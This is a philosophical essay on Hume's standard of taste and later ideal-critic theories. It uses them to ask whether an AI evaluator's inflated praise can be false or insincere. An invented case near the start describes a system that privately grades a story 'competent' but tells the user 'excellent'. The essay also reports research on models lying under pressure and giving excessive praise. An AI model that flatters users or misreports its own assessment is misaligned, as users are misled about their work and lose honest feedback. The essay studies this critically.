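# Hume's Standard of Taste and the Ideal Critic as a Measure of AI Praise

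## Whether praise of a work can be false

People judge stories, pictures and music largely by the pleasure they get from them. Pleasures differ from one person to the next, yet hardly anyone treats every judgment as equally good. In the philosophy of art, a standard of taste is whatever would settle these differences, or at least favour one side. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that the standard is the joint verdict of true judges, critics who have good sense, delicacy, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Later philosophers write of "ideal critics", who have those qualities perfectly. If something like this is right, a person or an AI system can be wrong in praising a work.

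In an invented case, a user submits a short story to an AI evaluator, a system whose task is to say how good a piece of work is. It can grade the story weak, competent, good or excellent, compared with short stories generally and not with first attempts. The system's own assessment, the grade it would give with no user to please, is "competent", but it replies, "This is excellent." Of six ideal critics, two would grade the story "weak", three "competent", one "good" and none "excellent".

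Most people defending the reply would start by saying that taste is subjective, so there is no fact about how good a story is and the system said nothing false. Hume states this defence carefully before he argues against it. A belief about a matter of fact refers to something outside itself, so only one of a thousand different opinions can be true. A sentiment (his word for a feeling, here the pleasure or displeasure a work produces) refers to nothing beyond itself. A thousand people may have different feelings about one poem, and all the feelings are right, because none of them represents anything in the poem. Asking for the poem's real beauty would be like asking whether a dish is really sweet or bitter, when the answer depends on the tongue.

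If the defence applies to the story, the six critics have no authority, because their placings are six more feelings and nobody can check the reply against a feeling. But the same reasoning would also excuse an evaluator that called the story weak, or one that called it excellent on Monday and weak on Tuesday. A user deciding whether to send the story to a magazine would learn nothing about it from any of these replies.

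The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) gives two answers to the popular version of this view. First, people who deny that there is right and wrong in taste still judge music and household objects, and act on those judgments, as if there were. Second, the denial is less modest than it looks, because if no judgment is better than any other, the denier's own judgments are beyond criticism. Both answers are stronger objections to the people who hold the view than to the view itself. A universal habit could still rest on a mistake, and the entry leaves open whether the whole practice is defective.

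### The argument against the reply

The opposing argument has four steps.

1. A verdict, that is, a statement about how good a work is, is correct only if it matches the joint verdict of ideal critics.
2. The joint verdict on this story is not "excellent".
3. So the reply "this is excellent" is false.
4. The system's own assessment was lower than "excellent", so the reply was also insincere.

Step 1 draws on Hume, but he might well have rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he held that verdicts of taste have no truth-value, so even the worst critic says nothing false in ranking a poor work above a fine one. Such a critic merely has a taste that others have no reason to follow. Some interpreters instead take Hume to mean that "this is beautiful" says roughly that anyone who perceived the thing under ideal conditions would feel approval, much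 as "this vase is brittle" means that the vase would break if struck. Such a claim is true or false even if it is never tested, which suits step 1 because nobody is going to assemble six ideal critics. The entry argues that Hume probably did not hold this view. If so, step 1 can still stand as a claim, but it needs support other than Hume's authority.

Step 2 is a weaker claim than it looks, because it does not require the critics to agree, and they don't. "Competent" is both the most common placing and the middle one, so pooling the six placings will probably give "competent" as the joint verdict. If a joint verdict has to be unanimous, there isn't one. "Excellent" matches no joint verdict in either case. But if there is no joint verdict, "competent" doesn't match one either, and the reply may have been neither true nor false, rather than false.

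The move from "not correct" to "false" in step 3 depends on what truth means in criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgment describes a modest notion of truth that need not commit anyone to a realm of aesthetic facts. On this notion, talk of truth may mean only that some judgments are correct and others incorrect or, more cautiously, that some are better than others. Step 3 follows if some judgments are incorrect, but not if some are only better than others, since one reply can be worse than another without being false.

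Step 4 does not depend on the other three. Suppose that taste is entirely subjective. According to the defence Hume describes, a sentiment is right because it is real wherever someone is conscious of it. This protects a speaker who expresses the sentiment they have, but an evaluator that rated the story competent had no higher rating to express. So even if the appeal to subjectivity fully succeeds, it rebuts only the charge of falsity, not the charge of insincerity.

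### Verdicts, liking and lying

The subjectivity defence is appealing partly because people confuse "it is excellent", a verdict on the story, with "I love it", a report of the speaker's response. Immanuel Kant, who read Hume's essay in translation, wrote that someone who finds Canary wine pleasant speaks only for himself, whereas someone who calls a thing beautiful "judges not merely for himself, but for everyone". Hume had similarly said of morals that a person who calls another's conduct vicious or depraved "speaks another language" from the language of private feeling, and expects the audience to concur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hume applies the point to art. If calling a piece of music beautiful meant only that the speaker had enjoyed it, the verdict would not recommend the music to anyone.

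Reports of liking can also be false, but their truth doesn't depend on the story's quality. A reader who says "I love it" and doesn't has said something false, even about a masterpiece, and a reader can truthfully say they love a story they would grade as merely competent. When the evaluator is an AI, "It is excellent" is easier to test than "I love it", because testing it doesn't require knowing whether the AI likes anything at all.

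AI praise mostly takes the form of verdicts, at least in the short exchanges that Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) examined in *Sycophantic Praise*. They sorted praise from four language models by whether it concerned the person ("You're brilliant"), the effort, or the product ("That's a strong argument"). Praise of the product dominated in every model, both overall and in the praise they counted as excessive.

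Praise is false when the work is not as good as the praise implies. It is insincere when the speaker's own assessment does not support it. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), it is a lie when the speaker believes it is false and says it to another person intending that person to believe it. Small changes to the example show how falsity and insincerity differ. If the evaluator had rated the story excellent and said so, while the six critics' judgments stayed the same, the evaluator would have judged poorly, and its praise would have been false but sincere. If all six critics had thought the story excellent while the evaluator rated it competent, the same reply would have been true but insincere. To call either reply a lie, one would also need to know what the system believed and intended.

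*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this separation to matters of fact. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to deceive. The model is then put under pressure, and a statement that contradicts its belief counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

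To adapt the procedure to the story, a tester could ask for a grade several times, in neutral terms and without mentioning an author, and treat a stable "competent" as the system's own assessment. Ren and colleagues did not attempt this, and deliberately left out propositions whose truth is subjective or widely debated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges a more general obstacle: honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, if it assesses anything. The invented case stipulates the system's private grade, which a tester would have to establish in a real case.

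### Sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what pleases them even when that makes its answers less accurate. Dictionaries define the word partly by motive, as insincere and self-interested praise of people with power or status. But Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that recent AI research has largely dropped the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in systems' output. A system can therefore be sycophantic without lying.

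Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, well above the 0.21 for language that conveys deference. The researchers disagreed considerably about other behaviours directed at the user as a person, so explicit praise is one of the clearer cases of sycophancy.

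The phrase "at the cost of accuracy" assumes that there is something to be accurate about. So does a popular definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, in which a sycophantic model favours responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Neither wording applies to praise of a story unless some verdict on the story is the truthful one, which the subjectivity defence denies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem because its definition requires no factual error, only that the system puts affirming the user ahead of independent judgment. The paper lists praise "without grounds" among the signs.

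Vennemeyer and colleagues instead compare the praise a model gives with the praise the context warrants, which depends on the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the user. A "Great job" is warranted for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but not for an engineer who does. Praise can be excessive in this sense without being false, since the engineer's sum is also correct.

Their results are still relevant to the story. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning tasks and in none of its responses to economics questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 29.6% and 3.8%. On the team's automatic measure, adding "What do you think?" to an otherwise identical contribution raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. Excessive praise was more common where there was no answer key and it is easy to appeal to subjectivity, although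 there may also be less to say about a correct economics answer beyond "correct".

None of the tasks was fiction, and the annotators were two of the paper's authors. Two experienced schoolteachers, untrained in the method, also judged responses, and their agreement with the authors averaged 0.454 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even the measurement of excessive praise relied on a few judges who only partly agreed.

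### Which evidence tests which step

The evidence for step 1 is mostly philosophical argument, both Hume's own and later philosophers' attempts to show that the responses of ideal critics determine how good a work is. Surveys of ordinary speakers bear on it less directly. If people who call a story excellent don't think they are saying anything correct or incorrect, step 1 misdescribes what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgment casts doubt on whether questionnaires can establish what people think they are doing, because their answers about correctness may not reflect how they judge in practice.

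Step 2 needs studies of how far human experts agree. Researchers can't consult ideal critics, so they use an expert panel, a group of real, qualified people whose pooled judgment stands in for the joint verdict. When the panelists' judgments vary as widely as those of the six critics, or more widely, the joint verdict is harder to determine. How this affects step 3 is a question for philosophers who work on disagreement between good critics. Hume thought some of these disagreements were blameless.

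Experiments that compare AI verdicts with those of experts show whether replies like the invented one occur, but they don't show that the replies are false unless steps 1 and 2 hold. Step 4 requires comparing what a system tells an author with how it grades the same work when it is not addressing the author. Records of systems in use can show how often praise is inflated outside the laboratory, but without the system's private grade they cannot show that the praise was insincere.

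## What Hume's essay on taste says

Hume wrote *Of the Standard of Taste* to fill out a book after he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him that the rest was too slim to print and bind. According to Theodore Gracyk, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hume's aesthetics, Hume made nearly two hundred corrections to the new essay over the next twenty years, mostly to the punctuation, and never changed the argument. Philosophers still disagree about which standard he was proposing, and about whether a judgment that departs from it is false or merely bad.

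Hume begins with the variety of taste, which he thinks is greater than it looks (paragraph 2). Everyone applauds elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, because the words themselves express praise or blame. When critics turn to particular works, they disagree, and it turns out that they meant different things by "elegance". Similarly, two readers might agree that a short story should be well paced but disagree about the pace of every story they read. Hume writes in paragraph 6 that people naturally want a rule that would reconcile their different sentiments, or at least a decision "confirming one sentiment, and condemning another".

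### Milton and Ogilby

The obstacle is the argument in paragraph 7 that all sentiments are right because none of them represents anything in the object. Hume adds that a feeling of beauty does mark a fit between the object and the perceiver's mind, but nobody can have the feeling by mistake because it would not occur without the fit. He attributes this argument to "a species of philosophy" and observes that common sense for once agrees with the philosophers, in the proverb that it is pointless to dispute about tastes.

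In paragraph 8 Hume answers with a different piece of common sense. He says that calling John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, the equal of Milton would seem as extravagant as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He says the same of ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison. Hume accepts that some people may prefer Ogilby, but says that nobody pays attention to their taste.

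The example doesn't refute the premise that sentiments represent nothing, and Hume claims only that it serves to "modify and restrain" the proverb. He allows that people apply the proverb when two works are nearly equal, but the example shows that they stop when the gap is wide enough. An evaluator that calls a competent story excellent falls somewhere between these cases, since the two grades are neither nearly equal nor as far apart as the works in Hume's example. His choice of Bunyan also suggests that what strikes everyone as absurd may only reflect the taste of the time, since few critics today would find it absurd to rank *The Pilgrim's Progress* with Addison's essays.

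### The rules of art and the test of time

Hume argues in paragraph 9 that the rules of composition are general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. They rest on experience, as the practical sciences do, and nobody can work them out by pure reasoning. Hume gives very few of these rules in the essay. In an earlier work he gave the rule that painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling and injury.

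Because the rules rest on experience, experience can also overturn them. Hume's example is Ariosto, the Italian Renaissance poet, who tells improbable stories, interrupts them constantly and mixes the serious with the comic. Hume thinks readers enjoy Ariosto in spite of these faults, for his clear expression, his inventiveness and his pictures of the passions. But if readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults themselves, however unexpected their pleasure, those features would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rules that condemned them.

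In paragraph 10 Hume compares judging a work to running an experiment, and says a reader's reaction is poor evidence unless the reader is calm, collected and attentive. Because small things can easily disturb a single reading, he puts more trust in admiration that lasts, a standard later philosophers call the test of time. His example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day (paragraph 11). Authority or prejudice may make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but foreigners and later generations don't share the prejudice and can see the faults. Envy, or knowing the author personally, can also hold back a good poet's reputation for a while.

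In paragraph 12, Hume infers from lasting admiration that certain qualities please people because of how human minds are made. When such a quality fails to please someone, the cause is a defect in that person. We don't ask a man with a fever to judge flavours, or a man with jaundice to judge colours. We call the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's "true and real colour", even if colour exists only in the mind. Beauty could have a standard in the same way if healthy minds largely agree.

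The comparison with colour works only if we can identify a defective reader without relying on the judgments in dispute. A doctor can recognise jaundice without asking the patient about colours. If the only sign of bad taste is disliking Homer, then "defective" just means "disagrees with the people who like Homer". Hume next tries to supply a better way to identify defective readers.

### Sancho's kinsmen

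In paragraph 15, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, taste wine from a large cask that is supposed to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The kinsmen have something close to what Hume calls delicacy of taste, the ability to perceive every ingredient in a mixture (paragraph 16). He holds that objects contain qualities naturally fitted to produce the feeling of beauty, though he repeats that beauty itself is not in objects. Most people miss these qualities when they are faint or mixed together.

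For works of art, the rules serve the same purpose as the key. To refute a bad critic, Hume says, we can state a principle of art, illustrate it with works in which the critic already feels its effect, and then prove that it applies to the disputed work, where he had noticed nothing. He must then conclude that the fault is his own. For example, a reader who admires a story's ending may agree that other endings fall flat when they depend on a coincidence. If someone then points out that this ending depends on one too, the reader has a reason, by their own standard, to think they missed something.

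Hume says the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though harder to prove. The key is therefore only evidence of their superiority, and it is incomplete evidence, because it proves that the wine contained iron and leather but not that iron and leather make a wine worse. Windsor (2023) makes this point in *Not Circular*, a defence of Hume's argument, and argues that the rules of art have to establish which qualities are beauties and which are blemishes. Even then, he thinks Hume's "must conclude" is too strong, because a rule gives a reason for a judgment that other considerations can defeat. Unnatural proportions, for example, may spoil an Italian baroque painting but do no harm to a cubist one.

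### The five qualities of a true judge

Delicacy is one of five qualities that Hume requires in a true judge. He describes them in paragraphs 14 to 22, then lists in paragraph 23 what goes wrong when each is missing. A critic who lacks delicacy responds only to the larger and more obvious qualities of a work and misses "the finer touches".

Hume says that practice sharpens delicacy. When people first meet a kind of art, their feelings about it are obscure and confused, and at most they can say, hesitantly, that the whole work is beautiful or ugly. With experience they can feel the merit of each part and say what kind of merit it is. Practice also means going back to the same work, because a first reading produces a "flutter or hurry of thought", and because some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

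According to Hume, we have to compare works to know how good one must be to deserve a word such as "excellent". Even the crudest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and it will delight a person who has never seen anything better. People tend to suppose that the most accomplished work they know is the best possible. Critics who haven't compared works admire frivolous beauties that should count as defects. Someone who had read only a handful of short stories could therefore sincerely rate a competent one excellent.

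To be free from prejudice, critics must set aside their relations with the author and judge as "a man in general" (paragraph 21). They must also take up the point of view the work was made for. A modern reader of an ancient speech has to imagine being in its original audience, with that audience's interests and opinions. Hume says that prejudice perverts critics' natural sentiments, so that beauties and blemishes no longer affect them as they otherwise would. He has in mind a critic whose friendship for the author makes the work seem better than it is. A flatterer who sees the work accurately but overpraises it has a different failing, which is not on Hume's list.

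Good sense is Hume's name for sound reason. It may not be an essential part of taste, but taste can't work well without it (paragraph 22). It keeps prejudice in check. It also lets a critic see how the parts of a complex work fit together and judge the work by its purpose, which for Hume is persuasion in oratory, instruction in history and pleasure in poetry. A critic of tragedy needs it to tell whether the characters' reasoning suits them. Without good sense, critics cannot appreciate beauties of design and reasoning, which Hume ranks highest.

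Windsor follows the philosopher Peter Jones in treating practice and comparison as procedures for improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are virtues in any field of inquiry. Delicacy is the only one of the five characteristics that belongs to taste alone, which is why most of the later objections concern it.

### The joint verdict and blameless differences

Most people lack at least one of the five qualities, so true judges are rare. Hume says in paragraph 23 that the joint verdict of such judges is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He then asks where to find them and how to tell them from pretenders, questions he admits are embarrassing. He answers that "these are questions of fact, not of sentiment" (paragraph 25). People may argue about whether a particular critic has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they do so by producing evidence, as they would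 about any other fact. He thinks everybody agrees that such qualities are valuable.

Hume adds that the standard is easier to find in practice than in theory. Philosophical systems replace one another, as Descartes replaced Aristotle, but Terence and Virgil keep their readers. People of delicate taste are few but influential. Many readers who would notice little by themselves can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, and each convert makes others (paragraph 27).

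Hume calls two kinds of difference among good judges blameless (paragraph 28). One comes from temperament. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, because young readers have warm passions and enjoy love poetry, while older readers prefer reflection. Hume says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend. The other kind of difference comes from the customs of one's age and country. Readers in Hume's day needed some effort to accept princesses who fetch water and kings who cook their own dinner. Hume thinks we look in vain for a standard that would settle either kind of difference.

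Hume limits this excuse. Blameless differences affect the degree of approval or blame, but they don't erase the boundary between beauty and ugliness. A critic may prefer comedy to tragedy, but "it is plainly an error" to approve of one kind of writing and condemn all the rest (paragraph 30). Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume’s ‘Of the Standard of Taste’*, gives the example of two true judges who both think *Macbeth* and *Othello* superb but prefer different ones. On this account, temperament could explain why one critic calls a story competent and another calls it good, but it could hardly excuse calling the story "excellent" if no qualified critic of any temperament would.

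The essay ends with an exception for morality. Critics should overlook odd customs and mistaken theology in old works, but when a poet describes vicious conduct without disapproval, Hume counts it as a real flaw in the poem, even in Homer. This seems to conflict with his requirement that critics be free from prejudice, since Homer wrote for an audience that shared his values. Christopher MacLachlan found the conflict so plain that he took the whole essay to be ironic. Winegar thinks the contradiction disappears once readers recognise how important good sense is in Hume's theory. If Hume is right about Homer, a critic's moral judgment can affect a verdict on a work of art, and refusing to enter into vicious sentiments is more than a difference of temperament.

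### The charge of circularity

The true judges' joint verdict is useful only to someone who can find those judges without already knowing which works are good. Critics of Hume have doubted that anyone can. Windsor sets out the problem in three steps, following the American philosopher Peter Kivy.

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones with the five qualities.
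3. Critics with the five qualities are the ones who approve good works.

Suppose an editor wants six people fit to judge a new story and picks people who admire the right books. If those books are right only because such people admire them, the editor can't identify the books without already knowing who is fit to judge.

In *Hume's standard of taste* (1967), Kivy tried to break the circle by arguing that only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good. People show good sense and freedom from prejudice in all kinds of reasoning, so an observer can detect these traits without mentioning art, and Windsor agrees. For delicacy of taste, Kivy relied on its resemblance to what Hume calls delicacy of passion, a heightened emotional response to the events of life. He suggested that emotionally sensitive people are likely to be sensitive to art as well.

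Windsor rejects this last step. Hume advises people with delicate passions to cultivate a delicate taste, so that the pleasures of art will make up for their sorrows, which suggests that delicate passions don't usually bring delicate taste with them. The two also seem to be different abilities. Delicacy of passion means feeling strongly about what happens, while delicacy of taste means noticing what is in a work, so a person who weeps easily may still miss most of what is in a poem.

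The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand offers another defence, arguing that the circle affects only our knowledge. The verdicts of true judges might make some works beautiful even if nobody could tell who the true judges were. Windsor replies that such a standard would be useless in practice, and that nobody would have a reason to believe it existed. Hume held that an idea means something only if we can trace it back to experience, so he can't easily appeal to judges whom nobody could identify.

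Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Lasting admiration across countries and centuries identifies some good works without true judges. Critics can then derive rules from those works by observing which qualities please when they are prominent. They can use the rules to test a person's delicacy by checking whether that person notices the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others. People who pass, and who have the other four qualities of a true judge, can judge works that no rule covers and that time has not yet tested.

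Windsor illustrates the middle of this process with two visitors to the National Gallery in London who disagree about two Caravaggio paintings. One points out that the disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. The other hadn't noticed, and admits that this reveals a lack of imagination. One such observation is weak evidence of a more delicate taste, but the evidence grows if the visitor keeps making them and the companion keeps agreeing that they matter. Admiring the painting isn't evidence of delicate taste, since nearly everyone admires it.

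The solution depends on how reliable and how independent the test of time is. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and historians usually credit the art critic Roberto Longhi with his rediscovery in the twentieth. Hume's remarks about influential people of taste in paragraph 27 raise the same difficulty. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, reads Hume as saying that works win universal approval because true judges approve them first and lead everyone else to do the same. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts.

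This answer meets the charge of circularity, because an observer can establish that people have admired Homer for centuries without knowing who the true judges are. It does less to show that the admiration is good evidence. If a few authorities recommended Homer and schools then taught generations of pupils to admire him, the agreement of all those readers would count for less than their number suggests. Hume says that mere authority can't sustain a reputation for long, but he doesn't say how long a reputation must last before we can rule out authority as the cause. His examples of lasting work also come almost entirely from the classical and European traditions, and Windsor suspects that Hume was a little disingenuous in speaking of a universal beauty.

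Kivy raised a further problem, an infinite regress. Hume wanted to turn disputes about the value of art into disputes about facts, such as whether a critic has good sense. But Kivy pointed out that to say someone has "good sense" is to approve of them as well as describe them. To decide whether someone's sense is good, we need another value judgment, and then perhaps a standard for that one. Windsor thinks this is less serious than it looks, because an observer can check a person's reasoning against the facts without relying on anyone's feelings.

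Even if we can find out who has the five qualities, Hume still faces the harder question of why they make someone a good judge of art. He again appeals to universal sentiment, as he believes everyone prefers a critic who has them. The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson later asked why people who aren't such critics should care what such critics enjoy. Windsor doubts that the preference is universal or that the list is right. Some critics need courage to defend a work against prevailing prejudice. People may best appreciate some dance music while intoxicated, even though intoxication impairs good sense. The critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging a painting without studying it first, contrary to Hume's advice about practice.

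Windsor suggests a more modest theory, with many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and qualifications for judges. This theory is more plausible than a single human standard, but also weaker. If it is right, an AI evaluator's verdict on a story could match the standard of one literary world but not another, so a user would need to know which world's standard "excellent" referred to.

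### Whether the rules or the judges are the standard

Hume's essay seems to contain two standards, the rules of art and the joint verdict of true judges, although its title names only one. His request in paragraph 6 for "a rule" or "at least, a decision" suggests both. A tester measuring an evaluator's praise against the rules would look for particular faults in the story, whereas one measuring it against the verdict would ask the judges for their grade.

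Wieand thought the standard of taste was the rules rather than the judges' verdicts, because true judges can be wrong. He still considered their verdicts a good practical guide to what the rules are. He argued that Hume's request for a joint verdict would be pointless if true judges never disagreed, and that when they disagree, some of them must be mistaken. He also argued that the kinsmen in the wine story make mistakes, since one misses the iron and the other misses the leather.

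Shelley accepts that true judges sometimes disagree but denies that this makes any of them wrong, because the difference may be blameless. On his reading, the joint verdict is a way to find out whether a difference is blameless. If one true judge disagrees with you, the two of you may simply have different temperaments. That explanation becomes harder to believe as more true judges disagree with you, but it is never ruled out, because a single true judge who dissented from the others, even one not yet born, would be enough to make it believable again.

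Shelley agrees that each kinsman is only half right, and points out that Hume changed Cervantes's story to make them so. In Cervantes, the kinsmen only report the flavours. In Hume's version, each says the wine would be good without the one flavour he noticed, which is wrong because the other flavour would still be there. Shelley concludes that even these remarkable tasters lack true delicacy, so Hume must have meant his true judges to be ideal figures who never err. Other scholars insist that Hume was describing real people. There is a separate dispute over whether perfect judges would always agree.

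Shelley explains the two standards by what each can do. A rule can settle every dispute about works with a certain feature, and it can persuade the losing side, as the discovery of the key did. A joint verdict settles one dispute about one work, and the loser may still feel the same way. Hume would therefore prefer rules, but he hardly states any. He describes the judges' five qualities in detail, so he has more confidence in the judges.

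Windsor reverses this. He thinks Hume cannot be more confident in the judges than in the rules, because Hume needs the rules to identify the judges. Hume nevertheless makes the judges' verdict the standard because rules evaluate works only piece by piece. Knowing that a hand in a Caravaggio is too large tells us very little about how good the painting is. Only a judge who has taken in all the parts and compared the whole with other works can say how good it is. This is the more convincing account of the finished essay, since Hume never calls the rules the "true standard" and spends most of his effort on the judges. It also suits the grading of a story, because somebody has to weigh the story's faults to decide whether it is "competent" or "excellent".

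In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) compares the true judges to judges in a common-law system and reports that the philosopher Noël Carroll considers the ideal critic redundant. According to *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024), the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, and it does not require them to agree. If so, the joint verdict of the six critics in the invented case might be the whole range from weak to good, which would still exclude "excellent".

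Shelley ends with a dilemma for Hume. If true judges are real people, they make mistakes and often disagree, so their joint verdict is neither infallible nor easy to obtain. If they are ideal, nobody can consult them, and describing their qualities brings us no closer to settling a dispute. Shelley still credits Hume with the insight that people prefer some critics' judgments to others', and in doing so presuppose a standard, whether or not they can reach it.

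### Whether Hume thought verdicts true or false

Suppose that the judges can be found and that their joint verdict on a story is "competent". Several of Hume's phrases suggest that he would then call the verdict "excellent" false, although this doesn't follow from the joint verdict alone. He writes that a defective organ of taste produces a sentiment that "may be pronounced erroneous" (paragraph 23), that a practised critic can judge "without danger of mistake" (paragraph 18), and that the healthy eye sees an object's true colour. People ordinarily regard statements about colour as true or false, even if they believe that colour exists only in the mind. In later work, Kivy read Hume as modelling beauty on colour.

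Gracyk's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the opposing case. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume writes, "Truth is disputable; not taste", and explains that the standard of judgment is what exists in nature, while the standard of sentiment is what each person feels. In "The Sceptic", he argues that someone could know all of a thing's qualities and still know nothing of its beauty. His example is Euclid, who explained every quality of the circle but never mentioned its beauty. A University of Oxford (2011) lecture on aesthetics treats this argument as the main one in the essay. Hume does not retract this view in *Of the Standard of Taste*. Long after paragraph 7, he still says in his own voice that beauty belongs "entirely to the sentiment".

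These passages support Gracyk's reading, on which verdicts of taste are neither true nor false. He attributes the rival reading, on which beauty is a tendency to please under ideal conditions, to Levinson, Anthony Savile and Mary Mothersill. One of his objections is that the rival reading would let us infer that a thing was beautiful before anyone had felt anything about it, which Hume says we can't do. Other scholars object to comparing beauty with colour and similar qualities because calling a work beautiful endorses it, unlike saying that ice is cold.

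Hume calls some verdicts "absurd and ridiculous" in paragraph 8, which may seem odd if verdicts are never false. The British philosopher Philippa Foot pressed a similar objection against his ethics. Gracyk finds an answer in Hume's general distinction between wise and vulgar thinking. Vulgar taste, like vulgar thinking, is hasty and capricious. Refined taste is steadier and better informed, and people approve of it when they reflect. These differences are enough to make one taste better than another without making either true. They are also enough for Hume's purpose, which he says in paragraph 25 is to prove that people's tastes are not "upon an equal footing".

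The "questions of fact, not of sentiment" that Hume mentions in the same paragraph are about who the true judges are. Whether a critic is practised or prejudiced is a matter of fact, and so, presumably, is the grade that true judges would give a story. But Hume doesn't say that the story's excellence is a matter of fact, and his contrast between fact and sentiment suggests he still thinks it isn't.

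The claim that inflated praise is false by Hume's standard therefore assumes that a verdict is false when it differs from the joint verdict, which Hume may not have believed. The rival reading includes that assumption, but Gracyk's does not. Whether this matters depends partly on how the evaluator words its reply. If it told the user that the best critics would call the story excellent, when they would in fact call it competent, it would be making a false claim about critics on either reading.

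## Theories that make ideal critics the measure of aesthetic truth

Hume may have thought that verdicts of taste are neither true nor false. Many later philosophers think they are one or the other, and have turned his standard into a truth condition, which states what must hold for a verdict to be true. King's *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* explains that this appeals to philosophers of art because they want beauty to depend on human feeling, but also want Milton to be better than Ogilby whatever anyone prefers. They want beauty to depend on feeling because tastes vary and a beauty that existed apart from all observers would be mysterious.

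Response-dependence theories promise to explain how people can be wrong about aesthetic value without making that value mysterious. They hold that an object has a certain property because of how people respond to it, or would respond in the right conditions. Colour is the standard comparison, as it was for Hume. Someone may fail to see that an apple is red, but we can explain what that person is missing without appealing to anything mysterious.

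### Pleasure under suitable conditions

The dispositional form of the theory treats a work's value as a tendency, like the brittleness of a vase:

*A work is good if and only if ideal critics would take pleasure in it under suitable conditions.*

The definition can allow for grades. King suggests that "delicious" might require a minimum amount of pleasure, and that "excellent" could require a large amount compared with what other stories give.

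Supporters can reach this definition by small steps. A thing is red if it looks red under normal conditions, and bitter if it tastes bitter. Supporters then say that a dish is delicious if it gives pleasure to those who taste it, and that a painting is beautiful if it gives pleasure to those who look at it. King thinks the problem arises in the step from "bitter" to "delicious". The conditions for tasting bitterness are matters of fact, such as having no toothpaste on the tongue. To recognise a delicious dish, a person may also need discernment and good judgment, and "good judgment" is itself a term of approval. The dispositional theorist was supposed to define value without such terms.

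King also points out that many normal people could be wrong about what is beautiful, even in normal conditions, whereas it would be very surprising if they were wrong about what is red. People were disturbed when they couldn't agree whether a photographed dress was blue and black or white and gold, but disagreements over novels don't disturb people in that way.

A dispositional theorist can answer part of this with Windsor's reply to Kivy that observers can test good sense against the facts. If observers can test the other qualities of a true judge in the same way, the theorist can describe ideal critics in factual terms, and ordinary readers can be wrong because they don't meet that description.

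Flattery is a harder problem for the dispositional theory, even if its definition uses appreciation instead of pleasure. King considers that change because some good art is painful and a person can sensibly call something beautiful without liking it, so pleasure may be the wrong response. King then imagines an artwork that audiences tend to appreciate because it flatters them. If the work is bad, the theory wrongly counts it as good. If it is good, the theory gives the wrong reason for its being good, since flattering people more would not make it better. The theorist could reply that ideal critics are immune to flattery. But if that means only that they appreciate works for the right reasons, the definition again relies on a value judgment.

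### Pleasure that a work merits

The fittingness form deals with flattery directly:

*A work is good if and only if it merits pleasure or appreciation.*

The response a work merits can differ from the responses it actually gets. King still counts a theory that uses ideal critics as a fittingness theory if its description of them includes evaluative terms such as "good sense", because it then spells out when a response is merited. On one reasonable interpretation, Hume's own theory is of this kind.

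However, "merits" now needs explaining. If a philosopher explains it in purely factual terms, King says, the theory turns back into the dispositional one. If nobody can, merit is as mysterious as the beauty it was supposed to explain. The fittingness theory therefore explains mistakes better but loses much of what made response-dependence attractive.

McGorrigan (2015), in *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, agrees with the philosopher Elisabeth Schellekens that talk of merit makes a theory sound more authoritative without adding to what it explains. On his view, a work's capacity to cause certain responses in ideal circumstances already explains how people can be wrong about it and how some can be experts. This explanation works for the inattentive or prejudiced reader, but less well for King's flattering artwork, where the fault may lie in the reason for the response rather than the conditions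 under which it occurs.

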